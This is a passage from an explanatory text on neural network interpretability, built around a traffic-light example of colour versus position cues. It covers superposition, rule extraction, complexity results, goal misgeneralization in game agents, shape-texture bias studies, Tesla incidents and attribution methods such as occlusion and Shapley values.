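When one feature is present, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two. ReLU units in the next layer turn the −0.5 into zero, so only the feature that is present gives a nonzero reading. Yet neither unit in the earlier layer represents a single feature. Unit 1 changes with all three, and its value of −0.5 could mean a pedestrian or a wet road. Switching it off would disturb all three readings.

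Features stored this way interfere with each other. When two occur together, each reads only 0.5, and when all three do, they cancel out and the result is the same as for a dry, empty road. Superposition therefore helps only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

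A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. We can't assume that the red lamp has such a direction in a given network. Elhage and colleagues caution that their networks were tiny and used artificial data, and that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

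In the traffic light footage, the red lamp is always the top lamp, so a single direction could represent both. An engineer who found a direction that was active at every red light would have no more reason to call it "red" than "top".

### Turning a network into if-then rules

Because hidden units have no names, researchers have tried since the early 1990s to translate whole networks into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then stop". Geng and colleagues review this work. One of the first methods, the KT algorithm of 1991, sorts a unit's inputs by the sign of their weights. It searches for combinations of positive inputs that are enough to activate the unit, then checks which negative inputs must be absent. It works layer by layer and rewrites the results until the rules contain no hidden units.

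The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. For example, a unit might have ten yes-or-no inputs, all with a weight of 1, and become active when the sum reaches 5. Its rule, written with "and" and "or", needs 252 clauses, one for every set of five inputs. With twenty inputs and a threshold of 10, it needs 184,756. In 1993 Towell and Shavlik shortened such rules by allowing the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold", which suits a unit whose weights are nearly equal. Their algorithm groups similar weights and replaces each with the group's average, so the rule is shorter partly because the network has changed.

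Other methods fit a decision tree to the network's outputs without using its weights. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this pixel brighter than 100?", that leads to an answer. Each question usually concerns one input, whereas a unit adds many inputs together, so a tree needs many questions to approximate a slanted boundary that a single unit can represent. Geng and colleagues conclude that the older methods often gave unfaithful approximations and did not scale. DeepRED, a method from 2016, had been tested on a network with 15 hidden units. When Geng and colleagues tried it on a digit-reading network with layers of 256 units, it aborted every time.

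The paper's own method, NeuroLogic, works on one class of image at a time. It selects the units that contribute most to the class and gives each a threshold, which turns the unit into a yes-or-no condition. It then runs the training images of that class through the network, records every combination of yes and no that occurs, and joins these combinations with "or".

For a small network that sorts irises by four measurements, this produced three short rules that made exactly the same classifications as the network. For two image networks, the rules were long and did not fully match the network's classifications. In the digit network, each digit needed an average of 1,636.5 alternative combinations over about 18 units. These rules were 89.38% accurate on new images, compared with 97.64% for the network. Some of that gap is deliberate, because the rules leave an image unclassified when it fits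 two digits. For ResNet-50, each class needed 236 alternatives over 15 units, and the rules were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network.

Geng and colleagues also offer a much shorter rule for ResNet-50: an image with a nose, ears and legs shows an English springer spaniel. The rule held for all 892 images of springers that they checked. But the network also has to tell springers from many other dog breeds, which also have noses, ears and legs. The conditions inside the network are thresholds on particular units, which may well respond differently to a springer's nose and a beagle's, and the words "nose", "ears" and "legs" leave out any such difference.

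A short rule can agree with the network on every test image and still be wrong. Suppose the engineers fit a decision tree to their car's outputs on ordinary footage, and the tree can test colour and position. Either test alone reproduces every output, so the fitted tree could be "stop if the top lamp is lit" even if the car uses only colour.

### How hard the questions are

Some of the difficulty can be stated mathematically. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how long a computer takes to answer precise questions about their decisions. All inputs in the paper are yes-or-no values. One question is whether the values of a chosen set of inputs settle the decision, whatever values the others take. If "the lit lamp is red" were one of the car's inputs, the engineers could ask whether that alone guarantees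 a stop.

With 30 other inputs, there are about 1.07 billion ways to fill them in, and each additional input doubles that number. With a decision tree, the computer does not need to try them all. It follows only the branches that agree with the chosen values and checks whether they all end in "stop", which takes no more steps than the tree has branches.

No known shortcut works for every network. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) produces 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as "and". A unit that computes ReLU(1 − x) acts as "not". Networks of these units can represent any logical formula. A method that quickly checked any network could therefore also quickly determine whether a given formula can ever be true, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

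| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these chosen inputs settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the remaining inputs give "stop"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

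"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and researchers widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder than NP. No question in the table is easier for networks than for trees, but finding a small set of inputs that settles a decision is hard even for one tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the analysis to groups of trees that decide together. For any fixed number of trees, four of its five questions have polynomial-time methods, but the power of the model's size that bounds the time can grow with the number of trees.

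The engineers want to know about the whole rule, and Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, analyse problems of that kind. One is to find the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision in every case. For a car with "red" and "top" as its inputs, the answer would be "red" under the colour rule, "top" under the position rule, and both under the either-cue and both-cue rules. For trees and networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem is easier than explaining a single stop, and for trees it takes only polynomial time. For linear models it is harder. The problem is still hard for networks, because even deciding whether a network ever outputs "stop" includes all the logical puzzles above.

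All of these are worst-case results. If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, no method can be both fast and correct for every network, but a particular driving network may still be easy to analyse, because training may never produce the networks that encode difficult puzzles. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on the worst case as a limitation and do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. A tree with a million branches counts as easy in their table, though nobody could understand it by reading it. The results also concern claims about all the ways of filling in the inputs, whereas running the network on one chosen image, such as a green lamp on top, takes a single pass through its layers.

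The questions could be restricted to realistic inputs, and *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies how difficult explanations are under this restriction. But if "realistic" meant "like the footage", the lamp's position would count as a complete explanation even for a car that uses only colour, because position is enough to predict all of that car's decisions on ordinary signals.

### Missing tools or a limit in principle

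*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), a complexity study of decision trees and similar models, contrasts these models with neural networks, whose logic lies behind "layers of opaque computations". Some researchers would object to the word "opaque", because each step in a network is a sum and a simple function that anyone with the weights can repeat exactly. In their view, we lack a good way to divide the network into parts that people can understand, much as someone with a program's machine code may lack the tools to recover its source.

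Elhage and colleagues suggest that, through superposition, a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which features do not interfere. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likewise describes networks with mixed units as compressed versions of larger networks that have one concept per unit. If that is right, the task is to undo the compression, and sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing attempt this. There is some mathematical reason to think it is possible, since a signal can often be recovered from fewer measurements than it has components, provided most of the components are zero. Barez and colleagues write that methods for understanding networks have lagged behind what the networks can do, but they report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

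This view is about the networks that training produces, not every possible network, so the complexity results do not refute it. But it also depends on a guess about those networks. Elhage and colleagues had trouble even defining a feature. They considered three definitions and used the third, a property that would reliably get its own unit in a sufficiently large network, though they admit this is slightly circular. Even if such features exist, the decision rule may not have a short description. There may be 1,636 alternatives per digit because the method was clumsy or because the rule really is that complicated, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy figures.

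The engineers only need to know how one output depends on two properties of one small object. That dependence could be simple even if a full description of the network would fill thousands of pages.

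## What behaviour shows when colour and position disagree

Engineers who can't read a network's rule from its weights can still run the network and see what it does. Colour and position disagree in only two inputs, a red lamp at the bottom and a green lamp on top.

| Rule | Red at the bottom | Green on top |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | stop | go |
| Position | go | stop |
| Either-cue | stop | stop |
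| Both-cue | go | go |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers, so the pair identifies the rule. One image would not be enough, because a car that goes when the top lamp is green could be following the colour rule or the both-cue rule, and a car that stops when the bottom lamp is red could be following the colour rule or the either-cue rule.

A real network is unlikely to be this tidy. Its output also depends on the distance, the weather and whatever is behind the signal, so the engineers would need many scenes, each in two ordinary and two conflicting versions. Making all four versions by editing one photograph keeps everything except the lamps the same. Suppose the car stops at 95 of 100 red lamps at the bottom, but also at 30 of 100 green lamps on top. The colour rule fits best. Position seems to explain the 30 stops at green, but the engineers should check whether the car also stops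 in those scenes when the green lamp is in its usual place. If it does, position isn't the reason.

Researchers have run tests of this kind on game-playing agents and image classifiers, where it is cheap to move a cue.

### The coin and the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The game keeps generating new levels, so the agent could not simply memorise a route. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that headed for the coin would have earned the same reward as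 one that headed for the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had got stuck or died, the test would have shown only that it could not cope with the new levels.

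Even an agent that ignored the coin would sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The real agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

The result also fitted a rule other than "go right". The agent could have been heading for the end wall, which the coin had always been next to. To test this, the researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

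The same system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. Its estimates were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked just before the wall. Although the agent and the critic had learned from the same levels, the agent's actions and the critic's estimates followed different cues. An engineer who looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

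The agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. In a hundred hours of driving footage, 2% would be two hours at signals like the one on Tipperary Hill. In a second, less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner during training, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

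The two cues don't have to agree perfectly for this to happen. In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

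### A colour preference that depended on the random seed

The test most similar to the traffic light example set colour against shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, so it seems to have learned a colour rule.

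In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the result. The game shrinks each frame from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, and they found that in a sample of 100 levels this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. So in many trials the agent never received the red line it appeared to ignore. A distant traffic lamp may also cover only a few pixels, so engineers who edit lamps should check that the change is still present in the image the network receives.

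Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. This cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In their first experiment, 100 agents learned to find a yellow line. The runs differed only in the random seed, which also determined the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. To check that the agents were still competent, the researchers counted the steps they took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, while one that moved at random took 96.

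Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents went for it, as if they had learned its shape, while others still went for the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that starts from the colour channels, the separate red, green and blue numbers for each pixel. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and pure yellow is full red plus full green.

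| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | 255 | 255 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 |

An agent can find the yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. If it uses only red, it can't see a green line on a black background, so it goes for the gem. If it uses only green, the green line and the gem look equally bright, and it can choose between them by shape. If this second agent must choose between the gem and a red line, it sees only the gem. It would therefore seem to care about shape in one test and colour in the other, although its rule had not changed.

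On black backgrounds, which removed some colour differences in the original scenery, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about both colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected them to keep choosing lines. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, and the researchers write that they cannot explain this.

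Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than moving at random when the lines were pure red, green or blue. A sample of ten agents would probably have included neither.

For the imaginary car, then, "the colour rule" could be any of several rules. One network might stop if the lit lamp is bright in the red channel, and another if it is dark in the green channel. Both are right about every pure red and pure green lamp, wherever it is on the signal, so both would pass the conflict test. A white lamp is bright in all three channels, so the first network would stop for it and the second would not. This could matter at night on a street with white street lamps.

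### A cat with an elephant's skin

Experiments on photographs have mostly set shape against texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed one cue at a time. Networks recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did. The networks may have relied on texture, but silhouettes and drawings also look very different from the networks' training photographs. The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, and started only from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

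People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them there was no right answer. When people chose one of the two categories in the image, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks tended the other way:

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
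| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

On ordinary photographs, people and networks had both recognised almost everything. Good scores on such photographs are weak evidence that a network uses shape. In a further experiment, Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. The right answer was still among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

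The researchers then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, up from 22% with the original photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7%. The same network design could therefore learn to use shape, but training on the original photographs did little to encourage this.

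### How newer models score, and a dispute about the score

The shape score from this experiment is the number of images classified by shape divided by the number classified by either shape or texture. Researchers still use it. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet*, a 2025 study of models trained on images that mimic how human vision develops, reports it for each model. But critics have found several problems with the score.

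Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the repainted images are hard for anyone to recognise. In one, an elephant's texture hides the shape of a keyboard. When people named the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When they named the shapes, it was 0.73.

The ratio also leaves out how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Researchers usually limit the networks' answers to the test's own categories. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose from all the labels they had learned, the first choice matched the shape on an average of 4% of images and the texture on 21%. The first choice therefore matched neither cue on roughly three images in four, and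 the ratio ignores those images.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a related problem with the original images, in which the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. Removing it from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Some of the apparent preference for texture may therefore come from how much of the picture the texture fills. A traffic light test could have the same flaw if the editor made the lit lamp's colour very vivid but left the dark lamps, which show its position, barely visible.

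Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images in 20 categories. It shows shape and texture separately, in forms that people recognise easily, and scores a network by how high it ranks the right label: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/100 for hundredth. ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, almost no preference, on the new one. Newer networks lean towards shape. Three versions of DINOv2, trained on images without labels, showed a significant preference for shape on both tests. All three versions of OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions, did so on the new test, but only one did on the old test.

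The new test avoids unclear mixtures, but it shows only which cues a network can use when each appears alone, not what the network does when they disagree. Suppose a car gives colour a weight of 0.7 and position a weight of 0.3. It would stop for a red lamp with no visible housing and for a top lamp of no particular colour. Neither result would reveal that the car goes when the top lamp is green.

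The size of the output can show how much each cue counted as well as which one won. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text. The picture and the text gave slightly different values for the same quantity. If the picture gives 0.60, the text gives 0.50 and the model answers 0.57, the picture has a weight of 0.7. In all six models, the picture's weight rose with the weight an ideal observer would give it based on each cue's reliability. In another experiment, the colour in the picture contradicted the colour language would lead one to expect, and the models reported the picture's colour on 64 to 79% of clean images.

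Engineers could use the same approach on a driving network by recording the number it produces before the stop threshold is applied. They should also repeat the test under different conditions. If the network gives more weight to whichever cue is more reliable, as those models did, it might go by colour in clear weather and by position when glare washes the colour out.

### Lights on a truck and letters on a flag

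Real roads sometimes produce inputs that nobody planned. In June 2021, Futurism reported on a Tesla Model 3 that was driving along a highway at more than 80 miles an hour behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The display showed a constant stream of traffic lights coming towards the car, which apparently did not try to brake.

In October 2020, a Tesla Model 3 mistook flags for traffic lights. The flags had the word "COOP" written vertically on them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights*.

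Both cases show that the software could pick out a signal by its appearance and miss the context from which a person would know it was cargo or a shop's flag. Neither is a conflict input, so neither shows whether the software relied on colour or position. No lamp on the truck was lit, so all four rules allow the car to go. Every letter on the flag was red, including the top one, so if the letters counted as lit lamps, all four rules would call for a stop.

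In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua news agency report, says the regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six crashes, a car using the system had entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system misread signals or did not stop fully at red.

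The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can end in a recall. On 2 September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) called it a preliminary evaluation and reported that incidents had continued since it opened. The regulator has moved a different Tesla inquiry to the next stage, an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the regulator has found enough to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. That inquiry concerns fog, sun glare and airborne dust, and covers more than 3.2 million cars. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes the regulator as saying that the system relies exclusively on cameras to detect the road ahead.

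On an ordinary signal, all four rules tell the car to stop at red. A car that drives through has broken every one of them, so the violation cannot show which rule it normally follows or whether that rule uses the wrong cue. The camera may have missed the lamp because of glare, the software may have matched the signal to the wrong lane, or the car may have identified the light correctly and gone anyway.

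Crash reports also lack the comparisons that make a conflict test informative. Nobody can replay the same intersection with only the position of the lamp changed. The reports leave out the red lights where the cars stopped, and the software changes over time. Tesla, for example, released an update in the same week that the inquiry opened. Incidents are more useful as a source of ideas for tests. After the incident with the flags, for instance, researchers could show the car the same letters in green, or side by side, to find out which property made them look like a signal.

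### A driving score that rose with more violations

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, shows how a car can run red lights without misreading them. Its driving system is trained partly by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. The part that learns to drive receives a structured description of the scene instead of camera images. Each stretch of road in that description is labelled with the state of its traffic light (red, yellow, green or unknown), so this part doesn't have to infer the state from the lamp's colour or position.

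In a separate set of training runs, a version with these labels but no reward for obeying lights had a red-light violation rate of 3.88%. This rate counted only scenes in which the human driver in the original recording had obeyed the light. Adding that reward lowered the rate to 2.03%. So a program can drive through a light that is labelled red if its training doesn't reward stopping enough.

At the same time, the overall driving scores fell by between 1.21 and 3.14 points out of 100 in all six tests, which paired three sets of scenes from nuPlan, a driving benchmark, with two kinds of simulated traffic. *DriveZero* explains that the benchmark score does not include red-light violations, so an engineer choosing between the two versions by score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

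*DriveZero* also reports that removing the traffic-light labels altogether lowered the scores by only 0.29 to 1.86 points. On one set of scenes, the version with no information about the lights still scored 93.35. It may have relied partly on the traffic around it, since other cars also stop at red. A high driving score is therefore weak evidence that a system uses the traffic light at all, let alone the colour of its lamp.

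### What a conflict test can miss

A conflict test covers only the cues that someone thought of. Langosco and colleagues could separate "go right" from "go to the wall" only because they had thought of the wall as a possible cue. The number of conflict images also rises quickly, from two for two yes-or-no cues to six for three cues and 1,022 for ten. An untested cue can also be mistaken for a tested one. Suppose the red lamps in the footage are dimmer than the green ones and the network stops for dim lamps. If the engineers make their test images by swapping the two lamps, the brightness moves with the colour, and the car appears to follow the colour rule.

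The car may also react to a conflict input because it looks unfamiliar. A car that brakes at anything strange would stop at both conflict inputs, as it would under the either-cue rule. A car that did not recognise a reversed signal as a signal would go at both, as it would under the both-cue rule. To rule out these explanations, the engineers need images that look equally strange but contain no conflict, such as a signal in a bright purple housing with the lamps in their usual order. If the car stops at that signal when the green lamp at the bottom is lit, then stopping at green on top is poor evidence that it uses position.

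Such controls don't remove the problem entirely, because a network could handle familiar and unfamiliar signals differently. It might use position when the housing looks normal and colour when it doesn't. A test with crudely edited images would then suggest that the network uses colour, even though position determines nearly every stop on real roads. Careful editing makes this misleading result less likely, and so does testing at a real reversed signal, although Syracuse has only one.

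The result also applies only to the network that was tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents were trained with the same code in the same kind of maze, yet different seeds gave them different preferences. Engineers who retrain a car's network would therefore have to test it again, even if nothing else had changed. The test is easy to repeat and requires no access to the weights, so a safety regulator could run it on a finished car using a signal with rewired lamps.

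## What covering or scoring parts of the image shows

Engineers can only run a conflict test on cues they have thought of. Attribution methods start from the image instead. They give each part of an input a score, called an attribution, that is meant to show how much that part contributed to one decision. The engineers could score an ordinary photograph of a red light and see which part scores highest. The simplest way to compute a score is to cover part of the photograph and run the network again.

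### A grey patch over a traffic light

David Brailovsky, a programmer, did this with a working traffic-light classifier he had built for a competition held by Nexar, a dash-cam company. He won the competition, and his account of the work appears in The Next Web's *I used neural networks to see what a self-driving car sees* (2018). Nexar supplied 18,659 photographs, each labelled as red light (53%), green light (28%) or no traffic light (19%). His final entry averaged the outputs of three small networks and classified 94.955% of Nexar's test images correctly.

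In *Visualizing which part of an image a neural network uses*, Brailovsky later examined a single network that was over 94% accurate. He had never told it to use the traffic lights, and he wondered whether it was responding to stationary cars.

His first photograph showed a red light, and the network gave "red" a probability of 99.99%. He made many copies of the photograph, each with a grey square of 64 by 64 pixels shifted 16 pixels from its position in the previous copy, and recorded the probability of "red" for each. He then drew a heat map by giving every pixel the average probability from the copies in which the square covered it. The probability was lowest where the square covered the traffic light. With a smaller square of 16 by 16 pixels, the lowest point was exactly on the light. In this photograph, at least, the traffic light affected the network's answer more than any stationary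 cars did.

The network classified the second photograph as "green" with a probability of 99.99%, and this time the probability stayed at 99.909% or above wherever Brailovsky put the square. It was lowest when the square covered a traffic light, but there was another green light in the scene. He left the first light covered and slid a second square over the rest of the picture. When both lights were covered, the probability of "green" fell to 0.25%. Either light had been enough on its own, so covering one changed almost nothing. If he had stopped after the first pass, he could have concluded that the network ignored traffic lights.

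He also looked at the network's mistakes. Many came from scenes with one red and one green light, where the wrong light had determined the answer. When the network missed a light, no region stood out and the method didn't help. The network reported a traffic light in one photograph that had none, and the heat map highlighted an illuminated parking sign. The photograph showed two such signs, but only the one on the right had this effect. He concluded that the method shows what part of the image the network focuses on, but "it doesn't tell us why it's focusing on that part".

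### One heat map, four rules

For the imaginary car, a grey square over the lit lamp hides both its colour and its position. The picture then contains no lit lamp, so the output changes from "stop" to "go" under all four rules. Covering a tree or a parked car changes nothing under any of the rules. All four can therefore produce the same heat map, with its low point on the lamp, and such a map doesn't show which rule the network follows.

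A small square might reveal a little more. If a network uses the two dark lamps below the lit one to determine position, covering them could change its output. A drop in the output would therefore be a reason to suspect the position rule, but not proof, because a network that uses colour might need the dark lamps to tell a signal from a brake light. The lack of a drop would not rule out the position rule either, because the network could be using the edge of the housing or the lamp's height in the picture.

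Unlike his heat maps, Brailovsky's training method bears on whether a network uses a lamp's position. About 2.4% of Nexar's photographs were vertical, with "up" in various directions, so he trained one of his three networks on photographs that he turned at random by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In an upside-down photograph, the red lamp is at the bottom of the picture but the right answer is still "red", so the training penalises a network that responds to the lamp nearest the top of the picture. But the sky turns with the lamps, so the rule "the lamp at the end nearest the sky" still predicts the right answer at every angle.

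### Four ways to compute a score

Let S(x) be the network's output for the image x, such as the number it compares with the stop threshold. Occlusion, which is Brailovsky's method, scores a region R by the drop in output when something else replaces it:

score of R = S(x) − S(x with R replaced by grey)

When a grey square covers part of an image, some of the drop in the network's score may be a reaction to the square itself, rather than to the loss of what it covers. A network trained on street scenes has probably never received an image with a grey square in mid-air.

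Gradient saliency doesn't remove anything. For each number xᵢ in the image, it computes the slope

∂S/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly. A tiny change can have no effect on a network that is already certain. Take a network whose output equals the lamp's brightness up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 2 the slope is zero, so the lamp scores zero although it is the only thing that matters. Brailovsky tried a saliency map too, but found the results unhelpful to look at.

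The slopes could still contain a hint about colour, because each colour channel has its own slope. In a network that uses the colour rule, slightly more green in the lit lamp might lower the stop output, and slightly more red might raise it. Researchers often take absolute values and average the three channels before drawing the map, which removes the hint.

Integrated gradients deal with the flat slope by starting from a baseline image x̄, which stands for the absence of every feature. The method moves in a straight line from x̄ to x, averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the total change in xᵢ:

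IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the brightness example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, the full rise in the output.

The baseline is usually an all-black image. A pixel that is black in the photograph then has xᵢ − x̄ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, however the network uses it. The unlit lamps of a traffic light are nearly black, and they help show that the lit lamp is on top. Integrated gradients can therefore score them near zero even in a network that depends on them.

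Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For n features, let v(A) be the output when only the features in the set A are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

where the sum runs over every set A that leaves out i, and |A| is the number of features in A. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change when feature i arrives. Somebody has to decide what the network receives in place of the features that have not arrived yet. SHAP, a widely used family of these methods, fills the gaps with values from the training data. An image has far too many sets of pixels to try, so the software blocks out groups of pixels instead, and the lit lamp again goes in or out as one piece.

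### Shapley values for a red lamp on top

It is possible to give the method more help than it would get from pixels. Treat colour and position as the two features and code each as 1 when present (red, top) and 0 when absent. "Stop" counts as 1 and "go" as 0. With two features there are only two orders, so colour's score is

φ_colour = ½[v(colour) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(position)]

Under the either-cue rule, v(none) is 0 and the other three values are 1. Colour scores ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, and position scores the same. Under the both-cue rule, only v(both) is 1. Colour scores ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, and position again scores the same.

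| Rule | Colour's Shapley value | Position's Shapley value | Drop when only colour goes | Drop when only position goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either-cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both-cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The either-cue and both-cue rules get identical Shapley values, yet they disagree on every input where the cues conflict. In Syracuse, a car following the either-cue rule would stay stopped at green, while one following the both-cue rule would drive through red.

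The calculation includes the outputs that distinguish the two rules, but they cancel in the score. With an absent cue coded as 0, v(colour) is the output for a lamp that is red but not on top, and v(position) is the output for one that is on top but not red. These are the two conflict inputs. Since v(none) is 0 and v(both) is 1 for all four rules, colour's score simplifies to ½[1 + v(colour) − v(position)]. The difference between the conflict outputs is 1 − 1 for the rule that needs either cue and 0 − 0 for the rule that needs both, so colour scores ½ under each.

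Integrated gradients also fail to distinguish the two rules when both cues are present. If r (red) and t (top) are each 0 or 1, the formula r + t − rt equals the either-cue rule and rt equals the both-cue rule. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where r = t = α, the slope for colour is 1 − α under the either-cue rule and α under the both-cue rule. Both slopes average 0.5, so colour gets the same score in each case.

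The last two columns of the table do distinguish all four rules, because removing one cue and leaving the other turns an ordinary red light into a conflict input. But a grey square can't remove a lamp's colour without also removing its position. The engineers would have to repaint or move the lamp in the image, by hand or with an image generator.

Some versions of Shapley values make the rules even harder to tell apart, because they fill in a missing feature with the values it usually has, given the features that are present. In ordinary footage a red lamp is always on top, so when only colour or only position is present, the method fills in the other to match. If half the footage shows red lights, v(none) is 0.5 and the other three values are 1 under all four rules. Colour and position then score 0.25 each, even for a car that uses only colour.

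### Maps that survive random weights

These examples use networks simple enough to calculate by hand. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so researchers have looked for tests that any sensible method should pass. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map meant to show what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased.

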